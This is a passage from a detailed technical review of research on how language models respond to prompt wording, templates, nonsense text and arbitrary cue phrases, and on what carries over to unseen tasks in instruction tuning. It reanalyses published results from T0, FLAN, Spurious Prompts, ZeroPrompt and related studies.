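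Human annotators agreed closely with the judge, but their marks also show variation that is lost in the averages. They assessed 50 questions per benchmark, each answered with all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. Correctness depended on the template for the other 27%, and for 48% of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues' conclusion that templates have minimal impact on correctness fairly describes average accuracy, but someone who asks a single hard question can still get a different answer by rephrasing it.

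Other evidence suggests that scoring matters. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analysed 140,000 answers from four instruction-tuned models and found that accuracy differences between formats depended strongly on whether software could extract an answer. When Sclar and colleagues required the output to begin with the correct answer, instead of comparing the probabilities of the options, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. The scoring rule could also change which format was better. In the stereotype task, removing the colons raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when scored by option probabilities, but in an almost identical comparison scored by the start of the output, removing them lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2%.

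Sadrieh has the opposite worry, that rank classification hides sensitivity, because the right answer only has to stay slightly ahead of the others, while the text the model would write may change a great deal. In Sadrieh's experiments, rank classification narrowed the gap between the best and worst templates for all four models. Both criticisms can be right, because the method can exaggerate sensitivity when a template invites a full sentence and conceal it when the label is the natural next word.

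### Dependence on form and use of meaning

Even after allowing for scoring, models respond to changes of form that a person would ignore. This is evidence that meaning alone doesn't determine their answers, but it doesn't show that they ignore meaning. The models that Ok and Lee tested used the passage well when it came first and much less well when it came last.

A model that passes the consistency test does not necessarily understand its prompts either. The smallest T0 barely distinguished sensible questions from misleading ones, yet it would look very robust if the test only compared paraphrases. Format sensitivity is therefore most informative when a study also measures how much the answers change with the meaning.

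### The strongest models of 2026

The 2023 spreads don't describe the leading models of 2026. *CombEval* (2026), a benchmark of counting problems, included reworded versions of its problems and gave credit only if a model solved both versions. This rule lowered GPT-5.5's score by 0.76% compared with the original wording. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lost more. Random errors also lower a model's score under this rule, so the small drop means GPT-5.5 must have failed on mostly the same problems in both wordings.

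Larger size and instruction tuning both seem to reduce prompt sensitivity. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity falls as models within a series get larger, and that almost all instruction-tuned models are less sensitive than their pretrained versions. Older results were less clear. In a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues that Sadrieh cites, the standard deviation across prompts was slightly higher for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model than for the 7-billion-parameter one (15.6 versus 13.3 points).

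Misspellings remain a problem for strong models. Zhu and colleagues found that typing errors in 10% of words lowered GPT-5.4's average over the four benchmarks from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning, the drop was larger, from 90.5% to 75.8%. *Brittlebench* (2026), by contrast, found that Claude Opus 4.5 lost less accuracy on altered prompts when it wrote out its reasoning. The results may differ because *Brittlebench* pooled several kinds of alteration.

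### Training for invariance

A developer can try to remove format sensitivity by training a model on several wordings of each task. Sadrieh did this with templates from PromptSource, using 48 training datasets and the 11 test datasets that the T0 team had held out. Shuffling several templates together for each dataset raised the average Rouge-L score by 1.4 to 4.1 points over training on one, depending on the model. However, it was only average at making the answers to individual items consistent.

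Sadrieh suspected that the templates interfere with each other. Each template produces its own gradient, the set of small parameter changes that would improve the answer to that version of the prompt. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama, the gradients of at least two templates had opposite signs for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. With five templates and random signs, at least two would disagree on about 94% of parameters, so the templates agreed more than chance would predict.

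One remedy, Prompt-TIES, merges the gradients differently:

1. It sets the smallest 20% of each template's changes to zero.
2. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining changes to find which direction is stronger overall.
3. It averages only the changes in that direction and ignores the rest.

In the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, Prompt-TIES and a close variant roughly halved the variation between templates on items the model could solve with at least one template. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained by adjusting only small added components. The gap between the best and worst templates remained large under every method, at 34% to 57% of the average score depending on the model.

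Sadrieh also inspected the six questions on which a model trained with shuffled templates had been least consistent. On four of them, the Prompt-TIES model gave the same answer under every template. This comparison favours Prompt-TIES, because almost any other model would look more consistent on questions chosen for the first model's inconsistency. On one question, the Prompt-TIES model was consistent but wrong under every template.

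Penalising a model whenever two wordings led to different output probabilities was unreliable. It gave the best results of any method on the larger Llama, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single template.

Other kinds of training can increase the influence of irrelevant wording. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, trained Qwen3-4B on pairs of requests that differed only in a person's race or gender, where this should not affect the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that a separate model scores highly, improved the answers overall but widened the gap between the answers to the two versions, partly because the scoring model gave the same response different scores depending on who the prompt mentioned. Objectives that compared the two versions slowed the widening, but none prevented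 it. One, which pushed the model to assign the same next-word probabilities to both versions, worked well on yes/no and multiple-choice tests, but in longer answers the two responses began alike and then drifted apart.

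## What happens when the form stays and the meaning is broken

The sensitivity test keeps a prompt's form and breaks its meaning. Webson and Pavlick did this with whole questions, such as the one about sports news. Later researchers kept the grammar of a sentence and swapped its words, or used software to search for unrelated text that raises a model's score.

### Sentence patterns as spurious cues

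*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) investigates whether grammar alone can trigger an answer. It defines a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech that occurs often in the training data, rather than a text with slots. For example, "Where is Paris located?" and "When was Rome sacked?" both follow the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle.

The pattern has nothing to do with geography, but if most of the training questions that follow it ask for a country, a model can learn to answer any question in that pattern with a country. This habit does no harm while new questions resemble the training questions, but the model might reply "France" to "When was Paris besieged?" Shaib and colleagues call a pattern τ spuriously predictive of a subject area d when P(τ | d), its frequency within d, is much larger than P(τ), its frequency in the whole dataset.

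To detect the habit, they write each question in five versions:

| Version | Question | Same pattern | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

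A model that relies on the pattern should do well on the antonym and random-word versions, and much worse when the pattern comes from another subject area. If it relies on meaning instead, it should do well on the synonym and paraphrase versions and have no particular tendency to output "France" for the others.

### An experiment with one pattern per relation

Shaib and colleagues built a training set in which they controlled the link between sentence pattern and subject. They took facts from a Wikipedia-based collection, where each fact joins two names by a relation, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. They gave each relation its own sentence pattern, with deliberately neutral wording. For countries, the model had to complete sentences like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" with "France". They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and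 13 billion parameters on 21,606 such examples.

They then tested each fact with the sentence for its own relation (in-domain) and with the sentence for a different relation (cross-domain), for example by putting Paris into the sentence for musical or literary genres. The table shows the share of correct answers for the smallest and largest instruction-tuned models.

| Version | 1B, in-domain | 1B, cross-domain | 13B, in-domain | 13B, cross-domain |
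|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Using another relation's exact sentence in the prompt lowered the models' scores by 0.51 on average, across all three sizes with and without instruction tuning. Neither greater size nor instruction tuning removed the drop.

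The antonym and random-word results are hard to explain by grammar alone. Both versions keep the original sequence of parts of speech, but the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.94 to only 0.93 with antonyms and to 0.13 with random words. If the sequence alone triggered the answer, random words would have done about as well as the exact wording. With the paraphrase, which keeps the meaning but not the sequence, the model still scored 0.84.

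The paper opens with an example in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but such answers were the exception in this experiment. Zewe's MIT News article on the study, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, reports that models often answered correctly "even when the question was complete nonsense". The antonym scores fit that description better than the random-word scores, which never rose above 0.28 for any model.

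The antonym scores have a problem too, because a high score is weak evidence that the model ignored what the sentences meant. In the antonym version of the country relation, Paris "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" something. To lack a detachment is to be attached, so the two reversals cancel out and "France" is still a reasonable answer. Another antonym sentence, in which one thing "rarely connects to" another, does reverse the meaning, but then almost any country would be a correct completion.

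The neutral wording also affects how to read the cross-domain drop. Every training sentence states only that two things are connected, so "France has a fundamental association with" could equally end in "Paris", "Europe" or "French". The wording is the model's only clue to which relation is meant, and fine-tuning taught the model to use that clue. Some of the errors look like correct use of it. When Shaib and colleagues put Catalonia into a sentence associated with the relation "is an instance of", the 7-billion-parameter model answered "province", which counted as a mistake because the expected answer was "Spain". The experiment shows that a few epochs of fine-tuning can tie a wording to a type of answer strongly enough to override what the model knows about a name. It is less clear whether the tie is spurious in this dataset, since nothing else in the sentence indicated the task.

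### Models with ordinary training

Real instructions usually do state the task, so Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they had not trained themselves. They used tasks from FlanV2, a later and larger version of FLAN's training collection, including sentiment in tweets (Sentiment140) and a version of NLI with explanations (e-SNLI). Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run each example through every available template and record which templates lead to a correct answer.
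2. Count those templates as in-domain for that example, and the templates that failed as cross-domain.
3. Rewrite the templates with synonyms, antonyms, random words or a paraphrase, and compare the scores of the two groups.

The table shows the share of correct answers in-domain, followed by the share cross-domain.

| Model and task | Synonym | Antonym | Random words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
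| OLMo-2-7B, tweets | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.59 → 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, tweets | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, NLI | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.89 → 0.72 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, tweets | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.67 → 0.22 | 0.83 → 0.56 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, NLI | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.72 → 0.73 |

The procedure itself causes part of the drop. A template that failed on an example in step 1 will often fail again with a few words swapped for synonyms, whatever caused the first failure. The researchers also discarded the examples that a model got right with every template, because these had no cross-domain group. The scores therefore cover only the examples on which the choice of template already mattered, and ordinary format sensitivity could produce the same drop without any link between grammar and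 subject.

The groups may also have been very small. GPT-4o's in-domain scores on tweets are all multiples of 1/16 after rounding, and its cross-domain scores are all multiples of 1/14. If the groups had only 16 and 14 prompts, the fall from 0.69 to 0.36 would be from 11 of 16 correct to 5 of 14, which would not be statistically significant.

OLMo-2-7B is the only model in the table that was certainly trained on these datasets. According to Shaib and colleagues, a model that relies on grammar should score high in-domain even with antonyms and random words, while a model that relies on particular words should score high only with synonyms. On tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with synonyms, 0.46 with antonyms and 0.15 with random words, which looks more like reliance on particular words.

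GPT-4o did twice as well on NLI with random words (0.89) as with synonyms (0.44). The scoring may explain this odd result. The researchers searched each reply for the correct label, so a confused reply that mentions all three labels would count as correct. In a clearer failure, GPT-4o-mini was asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a cheerful tweet on the computer game The Sims, and it answered "positive", as if the "not" were absent.

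The paper attributes Llama-4's steady NLI scores to memorisation of the examples. But memorisation should produce high scores in every column, and Llama-4 scored 0.72 to 0.84 when the meaning was intact and 0.53 to 0.60 when it was broken. A model that read its prompts and guessed when they made no sense would show a similar pattern. On tweets, some of Llama-4's scores rose and others fell.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. They did not test models that reason at length before answering, which include most of today's leading systems. According to Zewe, they hope to study such models next and to test whether training data with more varied sentence patterns weakens the effect.

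### How much meaning survives in broken text

A person pressed to answer "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" might well say "France" too. The human experiments with irrelevant templates found that people guess a sensible task when the text doesn't give one. A correct answer to a broken prompt can therefore come from a good guess about what the writer wanted. The more information a text's form carries without its words, the better that guess can be.

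Form carries a surprising amount of meaning. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most of the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a passage with invented strings, keeping the word order, the small grammatical words and endings such as "-ed". A model translated one of the resulting sentences, "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", as "He dragged a spare chair". Gemini 2.5 Pro translated a passage on American law, with "phlaint" for "law" and "sprarb" for "federal", into an accurate account of how federal law overrides state law. It got only the example wrong, writing about cigarettes where the original discussed labels on hearing aids.

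Memorisation can't explain all of this, because the researchers also used a sports article on the day it appeared. Gemini worked out that a player with "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" had 88 receptions for 884 yards, but it got the team names wrong and described a period of relative mediocrity as one of steady growth. In another test, the researchers changed a single nonsense word back to "Netherlands", and OpenAI's o3 then recovered nearly all of a Reddit post about whether a Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw. These examples are hand-picked, and the full results are still to come.

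*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about text that people can't read. The models extracted meaning from it by filtering out noise and using the context of what was left. Models fine-tuned on unreadable instructions also followed ordinary instructions about as well as models fine-tuned on readable versions.

So good performance on damaged wording is not by itself evidence of a shortcut. In Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas's passages, a model can infer the meaning of the invented words from the surrounding structure, and the passages are long enough to contain many clues. Shaib and colleagues put random real words into a single short sentence. Context can lead a model to read "phlaint" as "law", but "clouded" already has a meaning that conflicts with "located". This may be why models handled the invented words so well and the random real words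 so badly.

### Searching for unrelated prompts that work

Hand-written irrelevant templates, such as the remark about zoning, come from a researcher's imagination, and nobody selects them for their scores. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, instead ran a search for unrelated text that works. The text goes into the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's question. The search runs as follows:

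1. A generator model, Qwen3.5-27B, writes 24 candidate prompts for a benchmark. Its orders forbid any mention of the subject or of ways to solve the task, and encourage odd personas, rituals and protocols.
2. A filter rejects candidates that contain forbidden words. For mathematics, these include "number", "equation" and "calculate".
3. The model under test answers labelled training questions with each candidate. The search keeps the five candidates with the highest accuracy.
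4. The generator rewrites those five into 24 new candidates, and the cycle repeats for three rounds.
5. The best candidates compete on separate validation questions, and the winner goes on to the test questions.

One winning prompt for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, begins by telling the model that it sorts coloured tiles: "Four tiles fall into the tray, but only one fits the empty slot." The researchers compared prompts like this with seven general-purpose ones, such as a request to think step by step, and with PromptWizard, software that optimises a prompt for a known task. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge.

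| Prompt | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, one per benchmark | 42.74 | 37.70 | 57.77 | 73.24 |
| Unrelated, one for all benchmarks | 41.08 | 34.26 | 53.61 | 73.26 |
| PromptWizard | 39.61 | 34.12 | 58.13 | 67.99 |
| Think step by step | 43.84 | 35.93 | 49.35 | 59.79 |
| Best general-purpose prompt | 43.84 | 37.91 | 49.40 | 60.07 |

For the largest model, the unrelated prompts beat the task-aware optimiser by more than 5 points and the step-by-step prompt by more than 13. For the three smaller models, an existing prompt did slightly better than the unrelated ones.

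These figures describe the best of up to 96 candidates, chosen with labelled data. They show that some unrelated prompts work well, not that they usually do. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) suggests how unrelated prompts perform without such a search. Prompts based on well-known theories irrelevant to the task tended to lower accuracy, though one based on a made-up theory sometimes beat short descriptions of the relevant theories.

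### What the unrelated prompts have in common

The tile prompt is more related to the task than it looks. It describes four tiles of which one fits, much like a question with four options, and then tells the model to give a final letter without explanation. Other winning prompts have the same structure, with four catalogue cards of which one belongs in the drawer, or six beams of which one can bear the load. The generator was told to write prompts that "subtly induce a disciplined response style" while still making the model answer the question directly, which encourages this structure.

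Batorski and colleagues address the objection by measuring how close each prompt is to a description of its task. They average a model's hidden states over each text and compare the averages. The unrelated prompts were about as distant from the task as a request for a field note on restoring a lighthouse lens. But this measure mostly reflects subject matter, so it would place a story about tiles far from graduate science even if both involve choosing one of four things.

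The style of the answers probably explains much of the gain. The researchers limited every reply to 256 tokens, roughly 200 words. If a prompt encourages the model to work through a hard problem, the reply can hit that limit before reaching an answer, which a prompt that demands only the result avoids. The universal prompt for Qwen3.5-27B contains no story and tells the model to remove "all conversational elements, context, and justification" and give only the result. It scored 73.26, the same as the prompts about tiles and scrolls.

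The scores fit this explanation. On MATH500, which consists of competition problems that need long working, the model scored 46% with the unrelated prompt and 34% with the best general-purpose prompt. On OpenBookQA, whose elementary science questions need little working, it scored between 94% and 96% with most prompts. The model also scored well below its normal level with every prompt. Qwen, its developer, reports 85.5% on the hardest subset of GPQA and 86.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, but the model scored 54.4% and 67.1% with the unrelated prompts. Repeating the comparison with a much higher limit would show how much of the advantage comes from brevity.

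PromptWizard's prompts were nearly three times as long as the unrelated ones, so greater length does not explain why the unrelated prompts performed better.

The transfer tests also suggest that the form of the answer matters. Batorski and colleagues took prompts found for OLMo-3-7B on one benchmark and used them on others. Scores fell little between the two mathematics benchmarks. The MATH500 prompt scored 84.8% on GSM8K's school problems, compared with 89.7% for GSM8K's own prompt. The prompt found for MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, scored only 14.2% on GSM8K, presumably because it makes the model look for a letter when the answer is a number. Moving a prompt to another model could also lower scores. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 37.8% with OLMo's prompt and 53.2% with its own.

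In a further test, the generator wrote prompts made up mostly of gibberish, with strings like "q9&1!x". On GPQA, these worked as well for Qwen3.5-27B as the coherent stories did (55.2% against 54.4%). However, the example that the researchers print also contains "Pick the mark", "No extra text" and "Do not write more", followed by a request for only the option letter. The model may have found these instructions among the gibberish.

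The researchers also searched for prompts that made models choose option A every time, and gibberish failed at this. Qwen3.5-27B chose A for 57% of questions with gibberish, 92% with a direct order and 99.7% with a coherent story, such as one about a cave where only the first breath leaves a cloud. To get from the cave to option A, the model must have used the meaning of its system prompt. It mostly missed subtler hints, however. A story about an indivisible object led it to give a prime number on 15% of arithmetic problems, compared with 66% with a direct instruction.

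The main comparisons don't include a prompt containing only the formatting rule, so there is no way to calculate what share of a normal prompt's gain the stories keep. The researchers did test such a prompt on one murder mystery benchmark with the smallest model, where it scored close to chance. Adding an instruction to select one item, along with a role and a tone of voice, raised the score substantially.

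### How an arbitrary phrase becomes an instruction

Some wording helps a model even though it doesn't describe the task, and the training data can explain why. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B before any instruction tuning. When they forced its answers to begin with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. In the data from a late stage of the model's training, 83% of the synthetic examples of written-out reasoning begin with "Okay".

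To test whether this association was the cause, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of that data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. When answers had to begin with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data was right 2.4% of the time, and in one case it invented a problem about chicken nuggets. The model trained on the edited data was right 37.2% of the time, about the same as for answers beginning with "Okay" (38.3%). "Okay" kept its effect, perhaps because it already improved accuracy before this stage of training. When the researchers also put "Okay," in front of questions in the data, the model responded to "Okay," by writing a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

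The researchers controlled for answer length, which *Spurious Prompts* did not do. Opening with "Okay" made the unedited model's answers longer, but some other openings produced answers roughly twice as long as those and still scored below no opening at all. When the researchers cut all answers off at the same length, "Okay" still did better at cutoffs of 1,000 tokens or more.

The same method worked on an instruction in the prompt. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, "Think duck duck goose" elicited reasoning about as well as "Think step by step". The model may never have understood the original phrase and only learned what tends to follow it. Or the edit may have changed what "duck duck goose" means to the model, since people also learn what phrases mean from how they are used. The experiment doesn't show which description is right,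 but it does show that a phrase can produce a behaviour without describing it in ordinary English.

The mechanism does not fully explain irrelevant prompts. It needs a phrase that regularly came before the right behaviour in training, and remarks on single-family zoning are unlikely to have regularly come before NLI answers. The question mark and the pair of texts in those templates are better candidates for a learned cue. The association in the edited model also depended on context, since "chicken" still referred to a bird or a food when it was not at the start of an answer.

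## What carries over to tasks not seen in training

A phrase such as "Okay" helps only where training has linked it to the right behaviour, and training creates no such link for a held-out task. A model that still succeeds at a held-out task must be using the instruction or something the task shares with the training tasks. The shared feature could be the answer format, such as a choice between "yes" and "no", or the reasoning, such as comparing what two sentences mean.

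T0's standard tests make it hard to tell whether the model understands a new task or relies on a familiar format. According to *A Universal Discriminator for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2022), all of T0's test tasks amount to choosing from a few options, either listed answers or yes and no. T0 had never trained on NLI, but its paraphrase training had taught it to answer "yes" or "no" about pairs of sentences. To find out what carries over, an experiment has to change either the format or the task and keep the other the same.

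### Borrowing soft prompts from training tasks

Ye, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Enhancing Zero-Shot Performance of Instruction Following Model*, did this with soft prompts, trained vectors like those in the FLAN experiment. Their method gives the 3-billion-parameter T0 a soft prompt borrowed from a training task and leaves the model's own parameters alone:

1. For each of 230 templates from T0's training tasks, train a soft prompt of 100 vectors on up to 5,000 examples written in that template.
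2. Store 100 examples per template, each as the average of a small encoder's states.
3. Take 32 unlabelled examples of the new task and find the ten nearest stored examples to each.
4. Pick the soft prompt whose examples turned up most often, and place it before every test prompt.

Average accuracy over T0's 11 test datasets rose from 51.2% to 53.2%, and RTE improved most, from 64.6% to 71.5%. Using the best soft prompt for each template, chosen with hindsight, would have raised the average to 55.6%. The 11-billion-parameter T0 scored 60.8% without borrowed soft prompts, so borrowing them closed about a fifth of the gap to that model.

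Ye and colleagues tested which property of a soft prompt matters by comparing pairs trained on the same dataset. One soft prompt in each pair came from a template whose answer choices matched the target task's, and the other from a template with different choices. For example, "yes" and "no" as choices for film reviews would match RTE, while "positive" and "negative" would not. The matching soft prompt did significantly better on all three datasets they tried (RTE, COPA and WiC). On RTE and WiC, it did better whether the source task was paraphrase detection, sentiment or multiple-choice questions. Among the matching soft prompts, those trained on sentiment worked best, although judging a review has little to do with entailment or word senses.

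T0's scores here come from rank classification, so the matching soft prompts can't have helped just by making T0 output the right words. They must have changed which of the two answers it ranked higher.

The evidence that answer format matters is stronger than the evidence that it matters more than task type. T0 scored 50.7% on WiC, close to chance for a task with two possible answers. On RTE, the best retrieved soft prompt for each of the ten test templates came from PAWS, a paraphrase dataset, which also points to task type. However, sentiment soft prompts may not have been among the candidates, since a search that starts from sentence pairs will seldom find film reviews. Paraphrase detection also shares a layout with NLI as well as a skill.

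The search had the same trouble with CB as BART0's encoder did. For all 15 CB templates, it selected a soft prompt from a multiple-choice dataset that asks for the number of the right option. T0's score still rose from 45.4% to 49.4%, whereas BART0 began copying lines of dialogue. Rank classification may explain the difference, because it prevents a model from copying.

Ye and colleagues also found that adding templates to the library helped more than adding datasets, and they attribute this to the greater variety of answer formats. By contrast, in the FLAN experiments, which used ordinary multitask training, extra datasets helped and extra templates hardly mattered.

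### Removing multiple-choice tasks from the ReCross pool

Lin and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this one. They removed one group of training tasks at a time from the pool that ReCross searches for extra training examples. When they removed all the multiple-choice tasks, the score on ARC Challenge, which is itself multiple-choice, rose from 38.44 to 39.36. They hypothesise that similar reasoning matters more than similar format, because the model already knows the basic formats and more practice with them may only tie it to familiar subjects.

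The rise is too small to support much. The standard deviations over five rounds are 0.99 and 0.86, which gives a p-value of about 0.15. Reruns alone seem to move the score by a similar amount. Removing summarisation, sentiment, topic classification or paraphrase tasks gave the same ARC Challenge score each time, 37.94 with a standard deviation of 1.51. The search presumably retrieved nothing from those groups, so the examples should have been the same as with the full pool, but the score was half a point lower. On OpenBookQA, the same comparison differs by 1.3 points.

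ARC Challenge is also the exception among the target tasks that include answer options in their data.

| Target task | Full pool | Without multiple-choice tasks | Without topic classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 38.4 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 39.6 | 36.1 | 38.3 |
| PIQA | 41.4 | 39.6 | 40.4 |
| HellaSwag | 47.3 | 40.6 | 39.1 |
| Winogrande | 55.5 | 53.3 | 52.2 |
| Average of these five | 44.4 | 41.8 | 41.6 |
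| Average of the other five | 44.6 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

Removing multiple-choice tasks from the training pool lowered scores on the five tasks with options by 2.6 points on average and raised scores on the other five by 0.4. Removing topic classification lowered scores on the five tasks with options by 2.8 points, so the first drop may not be due to shared format. The removals may be too noisy to show what the useful examples have in common.

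The two papers don't really conflict. Ye and colleagues held the dataset fixed and changed only the answer format. Lin and colleagues removed whole groups of tasks, which changes the format, skills and subject matter together. They also removed the groups only from the search. BART0 had already trained on all of them, so the experiment measures how much a little more training on them helps, and some of the remaining tasks still list options in their templates. T0 had also learned its formats before Ye and colleagues began, yet matching the answer format still helped, which suggests that knowing a format is different from applying it to a new task.

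### A prompt that asked for "same" or "different"

Lin and colleagues found a much clearer failure in a BIG-bench task on film dialogue, where the model judges whether two lines have the same speaker. The prompt asked for "same" or "different", but T0 and BART0 replied "yes" or "no" and scored 0.00 and 4.40, respectively. After ReCross, BART0 scored 37.22, with a standard deviation of 13.26 over the five rounds.

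This task accounts for 92% of ReCross's gain on the five BIG-bench tasks tested. The average score across all five rose from 28.1 to 35.2, but excluding this task, it rose from 34.0 to 34.7.

Ye and colleagues used rank classification to test the same size of T0 on the film dialogue task. It scored 52.85%, and the 11-billion-parameter T0 scored 53.69%, both little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. T0 therefore scored zero because it used the wrong words, and probably also because it couldn't do the task. BART0's 37% after retrieval is below chance, so the extra training may have taught it little beyond the permitted words. If it guessed whenever it used those words, it used them on about three quarters of the items.

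In the experiments with shortened task definitions, performance on unseen label sets fell most when the list of labels was missing. Here the prompt named both permitted answers, but the models still tended to answer "yes" or "no", which is hard to reconcile with the view that T0 reads its prompts as instructions. This tendency belongs to small models of 2022, however. By 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could follow even invented labels.

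### Training on a thousand tasks

Training on more tasks might weaken such habits. In *ZeroPrompt*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) raised the number of training tasks from a few dozen to more than 800. They used Chinese public datasets and about 1,000 tasks from their company's software for analysing sales conversations. A typical prompt quotes one sentence from a conversation and asks whether the customer is enquiring about the effects of a medicine.

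The table gives scores on company tasks that were absent from training. The measure is AUC, on which guessing scores 50.

| Model size | 100 tasks, 128 examples per class | 80 tasks, 1,280 examples per class | 800 tasks, 128 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 70.5 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| 12 billion | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

The largest model led the smallest by 14.3 points with 100 training tasks, but by only 2.1 with 800. The last two columns use the same total amount of data, so the difference between them, 4.8 points for the smallest model and 0.7 for the largest, comes from task variety. Most of the smallest model's improvement came from having more data of any kind, since ten times the examples raised its score by 12 points even with fewer tasks.

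The company tasks are a useful test of whether models read the question. Most of them share a layout and the answers "yes" and "no", so they differ mainly in the question. A model that had learned only the format could not score 89. A model might still do fairly well without reading the question, by recognising the kind of sentence that matters in a sales call, so the result is good evidence that models read the question but doesn't prove it. Scores also rose with the number of training tasks when Xu and colleagues held out two of the six kinds of company task completely.

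The benefit was uneven outside sales calls. On the public datasets, adding company tasks helped with some kinds of task, such as classifying a speaker's intent, but the average did not rise steadily. Xu and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to cases where training and test tasks are somewhat similar, and add that nobody has a good way to measure that similarity.

Their experiments with public tasks alone suggest that answer format is part of what carries over. They started from a model that scored 17 on sorting news by topic and added other kinds of task one after another. Adding intent classification, which also requires choosing one of several categories, raised the score to 49. Adding sentence-pair tasks lowered it by 7 points, and most other tasks made little difference. Adding other news datasets at the end raised it from 50 to 81. The NLI score rose only from 32 to 39, and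 guessing among the three answers would score about 33. The tasks were added in a fixed order, so the gains might have come from different tasks in another order.

Xu and colleagues also removed parts of their prompt, which includes a soft prompt, a list of the possible labels and a description of the task. They trained models leaving out one part at a time, and split the test tasks by whether training had included any task of the same type.

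| Prompt | Types seen in training | Types not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 46.8 | 41.6 |
| Without the label list | 43.9 | 35.9 |
| Without the soft prompt | 46.4 | 35.7 |
| Description only | 44.0 | 30.2 |

The individual scores don't support the apparent pattern that the label list matters most on new types of task, which would match the result for unseen label sets in the earlier work on task definitions. About 86% of the drop in score on unseen types when the list is removed comes from three datasets that ask for the keywords in a sentence, which have no fixed labels to list. On the paraphrase and pronoun datasets, scores were slightly higher without the list. The work on definitions had a similarly odd result, and the change in training may again be the reason.

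A new task has no soft prompt, so Xu and colleagues tried copying the one from the most similar training task, averaging several, and filling the slot with random numbers. On unseen task types, these scored 41.0, 40.7 and 41.6, while leaving the slot empty scored 32.0. Choosing a similar task's prompt added nothing here, though Ye and colleagues gained two points from it. Ye's model, T0, had never trained with soft prompts, so an empty slot was normal for it. Xu's Chinese model had always had one, so an empty slot was unfamiliar, as raw-field queries were to BART0. Nearly all of the benefit from filling the slot again came from the keyword datasets, so even this effect of form was narrow.

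### Which training tasks matter most

The choice of training tasks matters as well as their variety. In *Not All Tasks Are Born Equal*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that training on a few key tasks, mostly question answering, worked better than training on all the available tasks, and that removing the key tasks substantially hurt performance. They identified key tasks without looking at the test tasks, by measuring how well training on one task carries over to another, and then gave them more weight in training.

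They explain the result by the general knowledge that question answering teaches. Question answering may also train a model to use the question. A sentiment dataset repeats the same few templates for every review, so a model can learn the task and stop using the question, whereas in a question-answering dataset the question changes with each example and the model can't succeed without it. This explanation, which nobody seems to have tested directly, predicts that a sentiment dataset with a different question about each review would transfer better than an ordinary one.

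*Eliciting and Understanding Cross-Task Skills with Task-Level Mixture-of-Experts* (2022) provides some evidence that related tasks use the same parts of a model. It trained networks that send each task through only some of their parts on 36 tasks, then tested them on ten others. Assigning tasks to parts at random lowered zero-shot performance by an average of 33.6% relative to the baseline. It evidently matters which tasks share a part, although tasks could belong together because of their format as well as their reasoning. *The Right Time Matters* (2024) argues that models do not group instruction data the way people do, so a usual category such as "multiple-choice question answering" may not be a unit that a model learns or transfers.

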